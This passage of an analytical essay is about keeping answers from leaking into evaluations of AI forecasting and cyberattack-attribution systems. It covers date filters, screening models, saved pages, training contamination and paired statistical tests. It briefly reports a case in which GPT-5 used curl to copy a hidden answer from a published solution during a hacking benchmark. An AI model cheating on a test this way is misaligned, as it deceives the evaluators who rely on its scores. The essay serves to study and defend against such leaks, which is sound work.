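The simplest way for an answer to get past a date filter is through a page that was updated after it was first published. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, but its publisher had since added launches up to 2023. A vendor's profile of a threat group can change in the same way. The Slate Otter profile, dated November 2025, gained a line about the port attack in June 2026. Mandiant updated the attribution in its Ivanti report nine days after publishing it, so a filter with a cutoff between those dates could let through the report with the later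 attribution.

A related-articles box can leak the answer even when the article hasn't changed. For the same missile question, the filter returned a 2016 article with a box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. In the port case, a 2024 post on Copper Wren's fake port documents might now have a link beside it titled "Copper Wren returns with BILGEPUMP". Discarding the page would remove the leak, but also the best piece of fair evidence.

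Date filters can miss pages that have the wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, which answered a question about NATO's expansion. A date filter would also let through the misdated list of the port attack's hashes. Checking the date printed on the page wouldn't help, because that date is wrong too.

Omissions can also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had started by 2024. In the port case, suppose a vendor publishes a complete list of the 2026 attacks by a rival group that also targets shipping. If the port attack isn't on the list, the system can rule out a leading suspect, even though the page never mentions Copper Wren.

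### The same searches before and after the outcome

A test of date filters is more convincing if it includes a record of what the search engine returned at the time. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made such a record for 150 prediction-market questions in September 2026, saving results from four commercial search services every two days while the questions were open. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated two of the queries for each of 60 questions, using the three services that had suitable date filters. A model given the outcomes checked for leaks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each set of results.

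| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved before the outcome | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, date filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Exa, date filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same search service. The leaks flagged in the saved results were mostly false alarms or facts that were already public, so the 10% is a rough estimate of how often the judge was wrong. With Exa's filtered results, Gemini did far better than the prediction markets. The markets' last prices before the cutoff scored 0.176 on the full set of settled questions.

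Missing dates explain much of the failure. Exa's filter removed every result dated after the cutoff but kept undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. Removing undated documents too would have discarded most of the material, since only 36.8% of all the documents Tao and colleagues saved had a date. Most of the 60 questions were about sport and culture, where a final score appears online within minutes, so the rates may not apply to threat reports. But the outcomes were only weeks old, which suggests that using recent cases doesn't make a date filter safe.

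### Site lists, marker strings and download limits

Blocking sites works when the answer is in a few known places. In tests by Han and colleagues, blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain from search, and the contents of a threat report can leak from more places. In the Ivanti case, blocking Mandiant's site would leave The Record's story available and would also remove any older Mandiant posts that an analyst could fairly have used.

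A list of approved sites has the opposite weakness, because it can exclude too much. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching only Wikipedia and news sources with clear, reliable dates. This would keep out most stray copies, but it would also exclude sources like the Prevailion blog post that helped Antil and Singh trace their attackers to Lazarus. Pages on approved sites can also change after the cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) deals with this for Wikipedia by having the forecasting agent read the version of an article from before the cutoff.

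Canary strings are unusual strings that researchers put in a dataset so that others can recognise copies of it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and search services, screens search results and downloaded pages for known canary strings and dataset addresses, and drops any match before it reaches the model. Screening for canary strings catches copies that keep the string, but not a vendor's report, which never contained one.

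A page that lists the hash of a file made for a particular attack was almost certainly written after someone found the file, so the hash can help identify pages that leak the answer. But a news story may name the culprit without listing any hashes, and some malware appears in several attacks, so its hash may come from a page about an earlier one.

Evaluators can restrict who downloads the test or what the system downloads during it. Access gates didn't protect HLE and GPQA because open copies were already online. Artificial Analysis restricts the system by letting its agent open only pages that its search tool has returned, so the agent can't go straight to a memorized address.

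That restriction doesn't work if the agent can reach the internet another way. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checked transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string. In one case, GPT-5 used curl, a command for fetching web pages, to copy the string from a published solution. An attribution system with a command line could fetch a threat report the same way.

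### Screening each page with a second model

A more thorough safeguard is to have a second model read every search result and remove those that leak the answer. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 forecasting questions. Four models answered them without search, with date-filtered search, and with date-filtered search plus a screening model. The search results came from a saved bank to keep the conditions comparable. The four models averaged 42.6 points out of 100 without search, 72.8 with the date filter alone and 58.5 with screening added.

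Screening therefore removed nearly half of the apparent gain from search. Not all of that lost gain came from leakage, because the screening model kept only 40% to 43% of the results and also removed harmless pages, such as schedules of future events.

Few leaks got past the screening. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed it, another model flagged 137 (1.37%), and human reviewers confirmed that all of them were leaks. The reviewers found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. The true rate among unflagged results could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the overall leak rate is probably below 2%.

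Leaks in a small share of search results can still affect many questions. Murphy combined a date filter, a screening model, date limits on data tools and a block on the addresses of pages that would show the outcome. A second model later flagged 1.5% of the search results the agent had seen, but the agent had seen about 18 results per question, and at least one was flagged for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search (18%). In a threat test, one page is enough to reveal the culprit, so the rate per case is the one to report.

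The tester also has to decide what to tell the screening model. Ma and colleagues showed it neither the question nor the answer, so it could look only for information from after the cutoff. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* gives its filter the answer, and the filter removes pages that state or strongly imply it. When the question was whether the film *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture, the filter blocked a *Variety* predictions article published before the announcement, although the article was fair evidence that a forecaster should have read.

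Choosing whether to give the filtering model the answer or have it check only dates is harder when the test asks who carried out an attack. A model that is told the answer is Copper Wren may remove the 2024 post on the group's fake port documents, because the post points strongly to that group. A model that checks only dates would keep the post, but would also keep a page with a false date or an early post that already names the culprit.

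A blocked page can also be a clue. When the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* blocks a page that the agent tries to open, the agent gets a message that access is restricted. An agent investigating the port attack might notice that pages about Copper Wren are repeatedly restricted while pages about other groups open normally. Dropping results silently, as Artificial Analysis does, is safer.

Paleka and colleagues argue that filtering can make the system's task easier than the one analysts faced, even when nothing leaks. Suppose a vendor's web report first blamed the port attack on the wrong group, and the vendor corrected that page a month later. A good filter would remove the corrected page, so the system would never see the mistake that misled analysts at the time.

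### A log check for threat data

Checking the search logs can reveal leaks that got past the filters. CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts for each new model as well as each new test, because a new model may find new ways to cheat. The log should contain the text the system received, including search snippets, because a page may change before anyone reviews the log.

A log check can start by searching the retrieved pages for two sets of terms. The first set contains the attack's hashes, domains, malware names and campaign names, and the second contains the culprit's name and every known alias. Pages that match both sets are the most likely to give away the answer, but matching can't settle every case.

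| Page in the log | Describes the attack | Names the culprit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April report on the port attack | Yes | Yes | Leak |
| Second vendor's report in May | Yes | Only as Slate Otter | Leak, which the search misses without the alias |
| 2024 post on fake port documents | No | Yes | Fair background |
| Database entry for one of the file hashes | Yes | No | Fair, unless it links to a page that names the group |
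| News story blaming "the gang behind the 2024 port forgeries" | In plain words only | By description only | Leak, which the search misses |

A language model should then read all the retrieved pages, including those without a match, and judge whether each one reveals who carried out this particular attack. It needs the full list of aliases and an instruction that general information about the culprit is allowed. Murphy used different models for screening during the run and for the later check, to make them less likely to share the same mistakes.

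A miss in *Agentic Time Machine* shows why the judge needs background knowledge. The question was which film would top a weekly box-office chart, and the answer was *Hoppers*. A search result dated April 2019 listed *Hoppers* first for a weekend in March 2026. The filter missed the later date in the result. It also missed the answer, because spotting it required knowing that the weekly chart reflected the weekend before. A judge without the background knowledge that Slate Otter is Copper Wren would likewise classify the May report as harmless.

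False alarms are likely to be more common than misses. The screening model in Murphy's system caught 93.8% of the leaks that the second model identified, but it also dropped 29.9% of the clean results. One was a page about typical June weather in Dijon, which it wrongly treated as a report on June 2025. If a threat test with 30 cases retrieved 600 pages, 40 of which leaked, a screening model with the same error rates would flag 37 or 38 of the leaks along with about 167 harmless pages, so about four in five flags would be wrong. It would miss two or three leaks, which could affect up to three of the 30 cases.

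A person should therefore review flagged pages before the tester acts on them, along with a random sample of unflagged pages. If the reviewer finds no leaks in *n* unflagged pages, the true leak rate among unflagged pages is probably below 3/*n*, so a sample of 300 with no leaks can rule out a rate much above 1%.

The last step is to block the leaking pages and rerun every case with a confirmed leak, including those the system got wrong. The tester needs to rule out false alarms first, because blocking a page that doesn't leak the answer would make the case harder than it should be. The tester then has to check the new logs, since the system may find another copy of the same report. Rerunning some unaffected cases without changes would show how much the score varies by chance.

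### Layers of safeguards or saved pages

The best argument for layered safeguards is that they leave few leaks and still let the system search something close to the live web. Scores may also track real forecasting ability. In *Agentic Time Machine*, scores on past questions with the filter on had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on live questions, whose answers didn't exist yet. That is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the 11 data points came from only five systems, three of which were run three times each. The correlation also can't show whether leaks raised every system's score on past questions by the same amount.

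A page saved before the outcome can't contain it. Saving the search results at the time also preserves their order, which no later filter can do. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got results about US politics, although the date became famous only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Saved pages don't prevent this kind of leak if a present-day search engine ranks them, as in *Bench to the Future*.

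There is strong evidence that a date filter alone is inadequate, but much weaker evidence on whether layered safeguards can match saved pages, because nobody seems to have scored the same systems on the same past cases under both conditions. Tao and colleagues compared saved results with date filters but didn't add a screening model. Ma and colleagues added one but had no results saved before the outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues didn't test saved pages or the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. According to Tao and colleagues, the forecasting project Prophet Arena has checked date-limited search against results captured in advance, but it acknowledges that ranking can still leak and that its leak detection makes mistakes. None of this work involved attributing cyberattacks.

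For now, saved pages are the safer basis for the main attribution score, because threat tests are small and one missed page can reveal the answer to a case. Live search with layered safeguards is better suited to a second score for how well a system works with the open web, especially if the tester publishes the safeguards with the result, as Han and colleagues advise.

Saved pages are easiest to collect for new attacks. A tester who started saving search results on 12 March, when the port captured the malicious attachment, would have a month of pages from before the April report. For attacks from earlier years, the tester would have to rely on whatever copies web archives kept.

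## What still leaks when web search is off

Filters and saved pages control what a system reads during a test, and switching web search off is the simplest such control. None of these measures changes what the model learned in training or what the tester puts in the question. In the invented port attack, the model may still use information from the April report that it learned in training, or a clue in the question.

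### The case for new or unpublished attacks

An attack that nobody has written about can't be in a model's training data, in a knowledge base or on the web, so the tester doesn't have to look for copies of the answer and can leave search on. On 16 March 2026, four weeks before the first report on the port attack, a system could have queried any database and opened any page and found only what an analyst could have found that day. With old cases, testers have to give up either some realism or some protection against leaks.

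The question would also contain fewer hints. A test item made from a published report reflects the choices of a writer who had already decided who was responsible. That is how AURA's input for the fake Indian postal site came to include Crimson RAT, which the attack didn't involve. A tester working from the port's own logs in March couldn't pass on a hint like that, because the tester wouldn't know the answer.

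The tester would save the system's answer and grade it once someone had published a credible attribution. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tests models on events that came after their training, though in a field other than security. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much models have memorized about old cases and how much the questions reveal about the answers.

### Training contamination in security research

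*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers read each paper separately, then compared their judgements. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 ratings on which the pairs still disagreed.

A review of 72 papers checked for nine common mistakes, including data leakage through training. It gives the frequency of leakage as 57% in one place, but its detailed count is 47 papers, or 65%. Fifteen papers had leakage throughout, five had it in part of the work, and 27 "likely" had it, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff. The firmer figure is therefore 20 papers, or 28%. AURA would also count as "likely", since its Lazarus report was online before all four models' cutoffs. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

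To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to spot vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They then retrained it with 20% of the test set added to the training data, then 40%, and so on up to 100%. The F1 score rose almost linearly with the share of the test set leaked, and the first 20% added 0.08 to 0.11. This pattern makes sense if the model mostly learns the leaked examples one by one and improves little on the rest of the test set.

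The size of that effect probably doesn't carry over to attribution. CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked examples ten times with the right answers attached, whereas a commercial model may have been trained on a particular threat report once, among a vast amount of other text.

The team also looked for memorised text in seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both of which Rani and Shukla used. They gave each model the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from one of the datasets and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even when the team accepted answers that shared three quarters of their words with the original.

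This is reassuring about word-for-word recall of code, but attribution requires much less memorization. A model only has to connect one domain or malware name with one group, and vendors repeat such connections in many documents. A model that can't complete any sentence of the April report could still name the port's attacker from its training data.

### What search agents know before they search

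*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six search agents without their tools on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. The agents still solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions, where a question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

The researchers then had people write 335 new questions, each depending on a fact that was published in the previous 90 days and that few people had written about. Without tools, all 11 models tested scored below 2%. With search on, they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers summarise the drop as 25 to 40 points, although their results show drops of 14 to 36. People using web search solved 30% of a sample from BrowseComp and 31% of a sample from the new test, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder.

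Much of the apparent search skill on an old test may therefore be knowledge the model already had. The researchers distinguish this from training contamination, because an agent can answer a question it has never seen if it knows a lot about the subject.

That distinction matters even more in attribution. A sample question in *LiveBrowseComp* starts with a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and ends with the year of a similar flaw in an older product, 2020. Attribution cases often have the same structure, because the attack is new but the group behind it is one that analysts have followed for years. A model that guesses a North Korean group from a South Korean target is using knowledge that any analyst would have, so a tester shouldn't expect or want scores on new attacks to fall to 2%.

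A model can also draw on knowledge from training while citing retrieved documents. On BrowseComp-Plus, more than half of the agents' queries began with an idea from the model's own reasoning rather than from retrieved text. An attribution system might likewise produce the name Copper Wren from training and then find reports that fit. Its written justification would cite real documents, so an analyst could not tell from it that the name came first.

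### Removing the attacker's name

CTIBench, the test built from 50 vendor reports, offers some direct evidence about memory in attribution. Alam and colleagues marked an answer as right if it gave the group's name or an alias, and also counted how often a model named either the right group or a related one, such as another Iranian group with similar habits. They then compared reports from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.

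| Model | Right group | Right or related group | Right group, before cutoff | Right group, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 58% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 74% | 35% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 36% | 25% | 29% |

Alam and colleagues conclude that memorisation helps to some extent. The numbers are too small to support much more than that. GPT-4 got 18 of 31 older reports right and 8 of 19 newer ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ from *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases, the standard error of the difference is

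$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

which here comes to 14.4 points. The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, so GPT-4's true advantage on older reports could be anything from −12 to 44 points. To have a four in five chance of detecting a real 16-point gap, a tester would need about 150 reports on each side of the cutoff. Two of the five models actually did better at naming the group in newer reports.

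The masking in CTIBench was also fairly light. Alam and colleagues describe removing only the names of groups and campaigns, although they tell the model in the prompt that malware names were removed too. They left the rest of each report in its original wording. ESET's report on the Iranian group OilRig, for example, has "same ol' rig, new drill pipes" in its web address. If the input included the title, replacing every "OilRig" would still have left this pun as a strong hint. GPT-4 got that case right, but nobody knows whether the pun helped.

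For AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues doubled the number of reports to 100 and replaced the original prose with lists of facts. GPT-5 wrote the lists, calling the group "they" and leaving out any sentence that named another group, and people then checked them. The lists make it harder for a model to recognise a passage it has read before.

| Model | Right group |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 35% |
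| GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22% |
| Qwen3 14B and Llama-Primus-Merged | 17% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 15% |

Llama 3 70B fell from 52% on CTIBench to 22% on AthenaBench. Better masking could explain the drop, but AthenaBench's reports are also newer, and its lists contain less detail than the originals. The marking may also differ, because CTIBench accepted any name that a chain of aliases connected to the right one. Nobody seems to have tried both kinds of masking on the same reports.

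AthenaBench also leaves some large clues in place. The instructions let GPT-5 include the group's "origin", which could rule out most candidate groups. They forbid any reference to the source, yet the sample item on APT41 ends with a note that indicators are available through Google Threat Intelligence. The same item includes three malware names.

### Whether a malware name gives the culprit away

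Rani and Shukla explain that AURA attributed the fake postal site to APT36 because of Crimson RAT, the Indian-themed domains and PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. PowerShell is widely used, so Crimson RAT and the domains probably mattered most.

They also print two cases in which AURA's first choice was wrong. For the Pawn Storm report it chose APT29 ahead of APT28, another Russian group, and for Antil and Singh's report it chose Kimsuky ahead of Lazarus, another North Korean one. The justifications cite the victims, common techniques such as phishing, and domains that imitated Naver, but no malware. Three hand-picked examples can't establish a pattern, but AURA chose the right group in the one where its justification named malware, and only the right country in the other two.

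The overall scores show a similar gap between country and group. With GPT-4o, AURA named the right country in 26 of 30 cases and the right group in 19. So in at least seven cases, the evidence was enough for it to identify the country but not the group.

The best data on how much a malware name reveals come from *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), an earlier version of *Kitten or Panda?*. It counts how many groups have a technique or piece of software that no other group in the same catalogue has. In MITRE ATT&CK, 34% of groups had a unique technique, and 73% had unique software. In Malpedia, a malware database, only 24% had unique software. Even after the researchers combined sources and added more information, 64% of groups had no behaviour that set them apart.

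A malware name can therefore identify the group behind an attack, but often it won't. These percentages count groups that have at least one distinctive program, not attacks that involve one. A program may also look distinctive only because nobody has recorded its other users. Even when several groups use the same malware, its name can make a guess much more accurate. ATT&CK lists more than 150 groups, so a blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. If only three groups are known to use the malware, a guess among them is right a third of the time.

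A name left in the input can also mislead the model. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found that models sometimes treat widely available tools as evidence for one particular actor. In one example, an agent attributed suspicious traffic to the QakBot malware because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from another program, IcedID. Leaving names in the input may raise a model's score on attacks by groups with their own malware and lower it on attacks that use common tools.

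The malware's name belongs in the question only if an analyst could have known it at the time. On the morning of 12 March, the port had a malicious file. The name BILGEPUMP came later, from the company that analyzed the program. If the file had belonged to an older malware family, security software might have identified it within minutes, and the name would be fair evidence. By that standard, Crimson RAT didn't belong in AURA's input.

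### What each remedy costs

Testers have four main ways to reduce these leaks, and they solve different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks first reported after the cutoff | Memory of the report | Clues in the question, and later reports if search is on | Few cases, which soon become old |
| Private cases | Memory of the report, and public copies of it | A public report on the same campaign | Outsiders can't check the result |
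| Simulated attacks | Memory of the exact indicators, if they are new | Names and habits copied from the original attack | No real culprit |
| Masked names or altered details | Obvious clues in the question | Less obvious clues | Some cases become unsolvable |

The biggest problem with testing on new attacks is the shortage of cases. A tester who finds four suitable attacks a month would need about eight months to collect 30, and about three years to collect 150. By then, the models tested in the first month would be long out of date. The cases may also be unusually easy, because attacks that vendors attribute within a few months are likely to have recognisable attackers.

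Incidents that happened after one model's training cutoff can fall before a newer model's. CTIBench had 19 reports from after GPT-4's cutoff, but neither it nor AthenaBench has any from after Claude Opus 5's. A model may also know about events after its cutoff. *LiveBrowseComp* leaves out major news events on the grounds that developers' later updates can add them to a model within days, and a major cyberattack might get in the same way.

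Alam and colleagues made ageing easier to detect by publishing only half of AthenaBench's attribution items. GPT-5 got 15 of the 50 public items right and 39 of all 100, so it got 24 of the 50 withheld items right. The public half was therefore harder for GPT-5 to begin with. If a later model improves much more on the public half than on the withheld half, it has probably seen the public items. This comparison works only while the withheld items stay private, including from the companies whose models the testers use.

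**Private cases.** A company that investigated an attack but never published its findings can give a model the evidence and compare the model's answer with its own attribution. It can use such a case for longer than a public one, because nothing about the case should reach the next model's training data. However, other researchers have to trust the company's attribution and scoring, and the victim may not allow the company to send the evidence to an outside model. One company's cases may also come from a narrow range of attackers, so a model that scores well on them might not do as well on another company's cases.

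A private case can leak even if the company tells nobody. Attackers often use the same tools on several victims, and another victim's investigators may publish their findings. If the port had kept quiet but a shipping line had published its case, a model could still have learned about BILGEPUMP.

Some tests, such as the *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, use simulated attacks. Researchers can run as many attacks as they like, and they know exactly which events in the logs are malicious. This works well for testing whether a system can detect attacks and identify the techniques used. It works less well for testing attribution, because nobody from Copper Wren takes part. The researchers can only imitate what vendors have published about the group, so a correct answer shows that the system recognised the published profile.

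Logs from simulated attacks can also contain identifying details from the original incidents. In Huang and colleagues' re-enactments, the logs shared names with the source reports, which made those reports easier to find. Replacing file hashes and domains would help, but a model might still recognise an unusual sequence of commands.

**Masked names and altered details.** Masking takes little work and can be applied to any number of old reports. A tester could replace BILGEPUMP with "a document-stealing program" and berth-plan.example with "a domain that imitates a shipping service". But a model may still identify the attack from its training data, since few groups have ever sent fake berth schedules to ports. Changing the port to a hospital would remove that clue, but it would also remove the real evidence of Copper Wren's interest in shipping. The altered case might then point to a different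 group or to nobody, even though the answer key would still list Copper Wren.

New attacks are the best of the four options for scoring attribution, if a tester can get enough of them. They address memorization without distorting the evidence, and the tester can write the question from what investigators knew at the time. Private cases are a good supplement for a company choosing a tool for its own use. Masked old reports are better for practice and for comparing versions of a system than for predicting how it would do on the next attack.

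### Is AURA's score a conservative baseline?

Rani and Shukla call AURA's results with search off a conservative baseline. They expect the system to do better on private or previously unseen intelligence, where it could fully use outside sources. Calling the baseline conservative is reasonable when considering only legitimate searches, since the test blocked those too.

In AthenaBench, Alam and colleagues compared GPT-5's threat attribution with web search on and off. Its score on the same test rose from 39% without search to 63% with it. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 24-point gain came from leaks, because they don't report checking which pages GPT-5 read. They had rewritten the reports partly to make answers harder to look up, but a search for the malware names or domains in the APT41 item could easily lead to a page that names the group.

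An example from another AthenaBench task suggests that some answers did leak. The question described an attacker plugging a remote-control device into a computer and asked for the right defence. GPT-5 got it wrong without search but right with search, citing an ATT&CK page on that type of attack. Alam and colleagues had built this task's questions and answers from ATT&CK, so GPT-5 had apparently found the source of the answer.

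For AURA, the question is whether the help it lost outweighed the help it shouldn't have had. Let *c* be the score it would get on clean cases with fair searching allowed, *h* the points it lost because it couldn't search, and *u* the points it gained from memory, overlapping documents and revealing inputs. Then

$$\text{observed score}=c-h+u$$

and the observed score is conservative only if *h* is larger than *u*. Neither number is known for AURA, but the other tests give a rough idea of the possible sizes. Suppose half of GPT-5's 24-point gain on AthenaBench came from fair searching, so *h* is 12, and suppose memory helped AURA as much as it may have helped GPT-4 on older CTIBench reports, so *u* is 16. AURA's 63% would then be four points too high. If three quarters of the gain was fair, *h* would be 18 and the score would be two points too low. These are illustrations from other systems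 and other cases, and they leave out any help from overlapping documents or malware names, but they show that the answer could easily go either way.

Some evidence supports Rani and Shukla. AURA's printed first choice was wrong for both the Lazarus and the Pawn Storm reports, even though at least some of the models could have read those reports in training. These answers show no sign that any of the models had memorised the two attributions.

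AURA's stored documents may also have made its answers worse in some cases. On BrowseComp-Plus, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly without any tools. When they could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed, the average fell to 6.2%, perhaps because the remaining pages led them away from answers they could have given from memory. AURA's knowledge base had no copy of the test report either, and reports on similar groups might have misled the model in the same way. The agent that checks relevance should have limited this effect.

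The expectation that AURA would do better on unseen cases is harder to defend because it combines two changes that may have opposite effects. Switching search on should help, but moving to unseen attacks may hurt, because a model can't remember an attack that nobody has published and the web has less information about it. Three of the five models in CTIBench named the right group less often for reports from after their cutoffs, even though those reports contained a full account of the attack. Raw evidence from a new attack would probably be even harder to attribute, since nobody would yet have picked out the important parts or named the malware.

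## A test that separates the sources of a score

A tester could run the same system on the same incidents five times, changing only the documents it can reach. Comparing the scores could provide estimates of most of what a score like AURA's 63% leaves unknown, namely how much the system gained from memory and leaks and how much it lost without search.

### Five runs of the same incidents

| Run | What the system can use |
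|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question and whatever the model learned in training |
| Knowledge base only | The same, plus stored threat reports |
| Fixed pages | The same, plus web pages that someone saved before the incident |
| Blocked search | The knowledge base and the live web, without the source report and its known copies |
| Open search | The knowledge base and the whole live web |

The closest precedent is a study by Han and colleagues, who ran general-knowledge tests under five search conditions. In one, agents could search only Hugging Face, which gave a rough upper limit on how much copying from that site could help. Someone testing a system on past incidents can find a similar limit by giving it the source report. If the name it gives is still marked wrong, either it misread the report or the marking rule rejected an alias.

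| Comparison | What it estimates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base minus closed-book | The effect of stored reports | Fair background from a second vendor's report on the same attack |
| Fixed pages minus knowledge base | The effect of older web pages | A lack of useful pages from a failure to find them |
| Open minus blocked search | The effect of the source report and its known copies | The answer itself from fair background on the same pages |
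| Blocked search minus fixed pages | Whatever else the live web adds | Copies the tester missed from fair pages that nobody saved |

The amount that leaks add to the open-search score probably lies between two differences. The open-search score minus the blocked-search score is usually too low, because the system may find a copy that the tester missed. The open-search score minus the fixed-pages score is usually too high, because live search also finds fair pages that are missing from the collection. The tester has a good estimate if the two differences are close, but someone has to read the logs if they are far apart.

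Comparing the five runs cannot show whether a clue in the question raised the scores, because every run uses the same question. If a malware name identifies the culprit, it raises all five scores. To measure that effect, the tester would have to run the incidents again without the name.

The runs also have to be independent. AURA's chatbot has a conversational memory that stores earlier queries, attributions and justifications. Unless the tester clears it, an answer from the open-search run could reappear in the closed-book run.

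### How memory and leaks would appear in the results

The tester should also split the incidents by whether their first public report came before or after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the system uses several models, the latest of their cutoffs is the safe choice. Rani and Shukla used GPT-4o for every agent in AURA except the one that names the culprit, so even their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet depended partly on GPT-4o.

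Here are invented results for 60 incidents, as numbers of correct answers.

| Run | 30 older incidents | 30 newer incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 15 | 8 |
| Knowledge base only | 17 | 11 |
| Fixed pages | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked search | 21 | 17 |
| Open search | 24 | 22 |

Memory would explain why the system, without any documents, solves 15 older incidents but only eight newer ones. On the newer incidents, stored reports and older web pages raise the score from eight to 15, which is useful retrieval if the tester has cleaned both collections properly. Switching from fixed pages to blocked search raises it to 17, and those two extra answers could come from missed copies or from fair pages. The source reports and their known copies account for the rise from 17 to 22. Leaks therefore add between five and seven correct answers.

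If a paper reported only the closed-book and open-search scores, all 14 extra answers on the newer incidents would appear to come from search. If it reported only the open-search scores of 24 and 22, leaked answers would make up for what the model doesn't remember, and readers might conclude that memory hardly mattered.

The estimate of memory is the weakest of these because it compares different incidents, and the older ones may be easier or harder than the newer ones. The closed-book gap between the two groups is 23 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 47.

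A second model with an earlier cutoff would help. Suppose one model's cutoff is January and the other's is July, so that incidents first reported in spring fall between the two. If the July model solves six more of 30 spring incidents than the January model, but only two more of 30 incidents reported after July, memory probably explains about four of the six.

### Comparing each case with itself

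For the other comparisons, each incident can serve as its own control. The totals of 17 and 22 for the newer incidents could come from the following results.

| | Right with open search | Wrong with open search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with blocked search** | 16 | 1 |
| **Wrong with blocked search** | 6 | 7 |

Open search gained six correct answers and lost one. The other 23 cases had the same result in both runs, so they don't indicate which run was better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the seven that changed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses the exact version of this test and notes that pairing controls for the difficulty of each item.

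If the source reports made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of at most one loss in seven is (1 + 7)/128. Doubling it allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{7}{0}+\binom{7}{1}}{2^7}=2\times\frac{1+7}{128}=0.125$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). With six gains and no losses, *p* would be 0.03, so a single spoiled answer makes a large difference. With five changes or fewer, *p* can't fall below 0.05 even if they all go the same way. The result doesn't show that the leaks were harmless, because the test is too small to rule out an effect.

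The estimated gain is 16.7 points, with a margin of 24 points either way if the runs are treated as two separate samples. With pairing, the usual approximation gives a margin of 16 points, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 33 and just excludes zero. The exact test is less favourable but more trustworthy here, because the approximation assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that single-model intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

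### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose the source reports correct 20% of cases and spoil 5%. A tester might want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *g* is the share of cases gained and *l* the share lost, the number needed is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{g+l}+0.84\sqrt{g+l-(g-l)^2}\right)^2}{(g-l)^2}$$

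Here *g* + *l* is 0.25 and *g* − *l* is 0.15, so

$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.5+0.84\times0.477)^2}{0.15^2}=\frac{1.381^2}{0.0225}\approx85$$

The exact test is a little stricter and would need 90 to 95 cases. Without pairing, the tester would need about 170 cases per condition.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that the power of a paired test depends on the number of cases, the difference in accuracy and how often the two sets of answers agree. If the reports corrected 15% of the answers and made none wrong, the net gain would still be 15 points, but about 50 cases would be enough to detect it.

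With 30 cases, the exact test would detect the original effect only about 24% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest effect a test can reliably detect before deciding whether to run it. If the result changes in a quarter of the 30 cases, that smallest effect is about 25 percentage points, so nearly every change would have to be from wrong to right.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If Lazarus carried out 20 of the 85 incidents, one well-indexed profile of the group could affect the results for many of them, and the test would contain less information than its size suggests. The best remedy is to collect incidents from many groups, because Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for related questions also fails in small tests.

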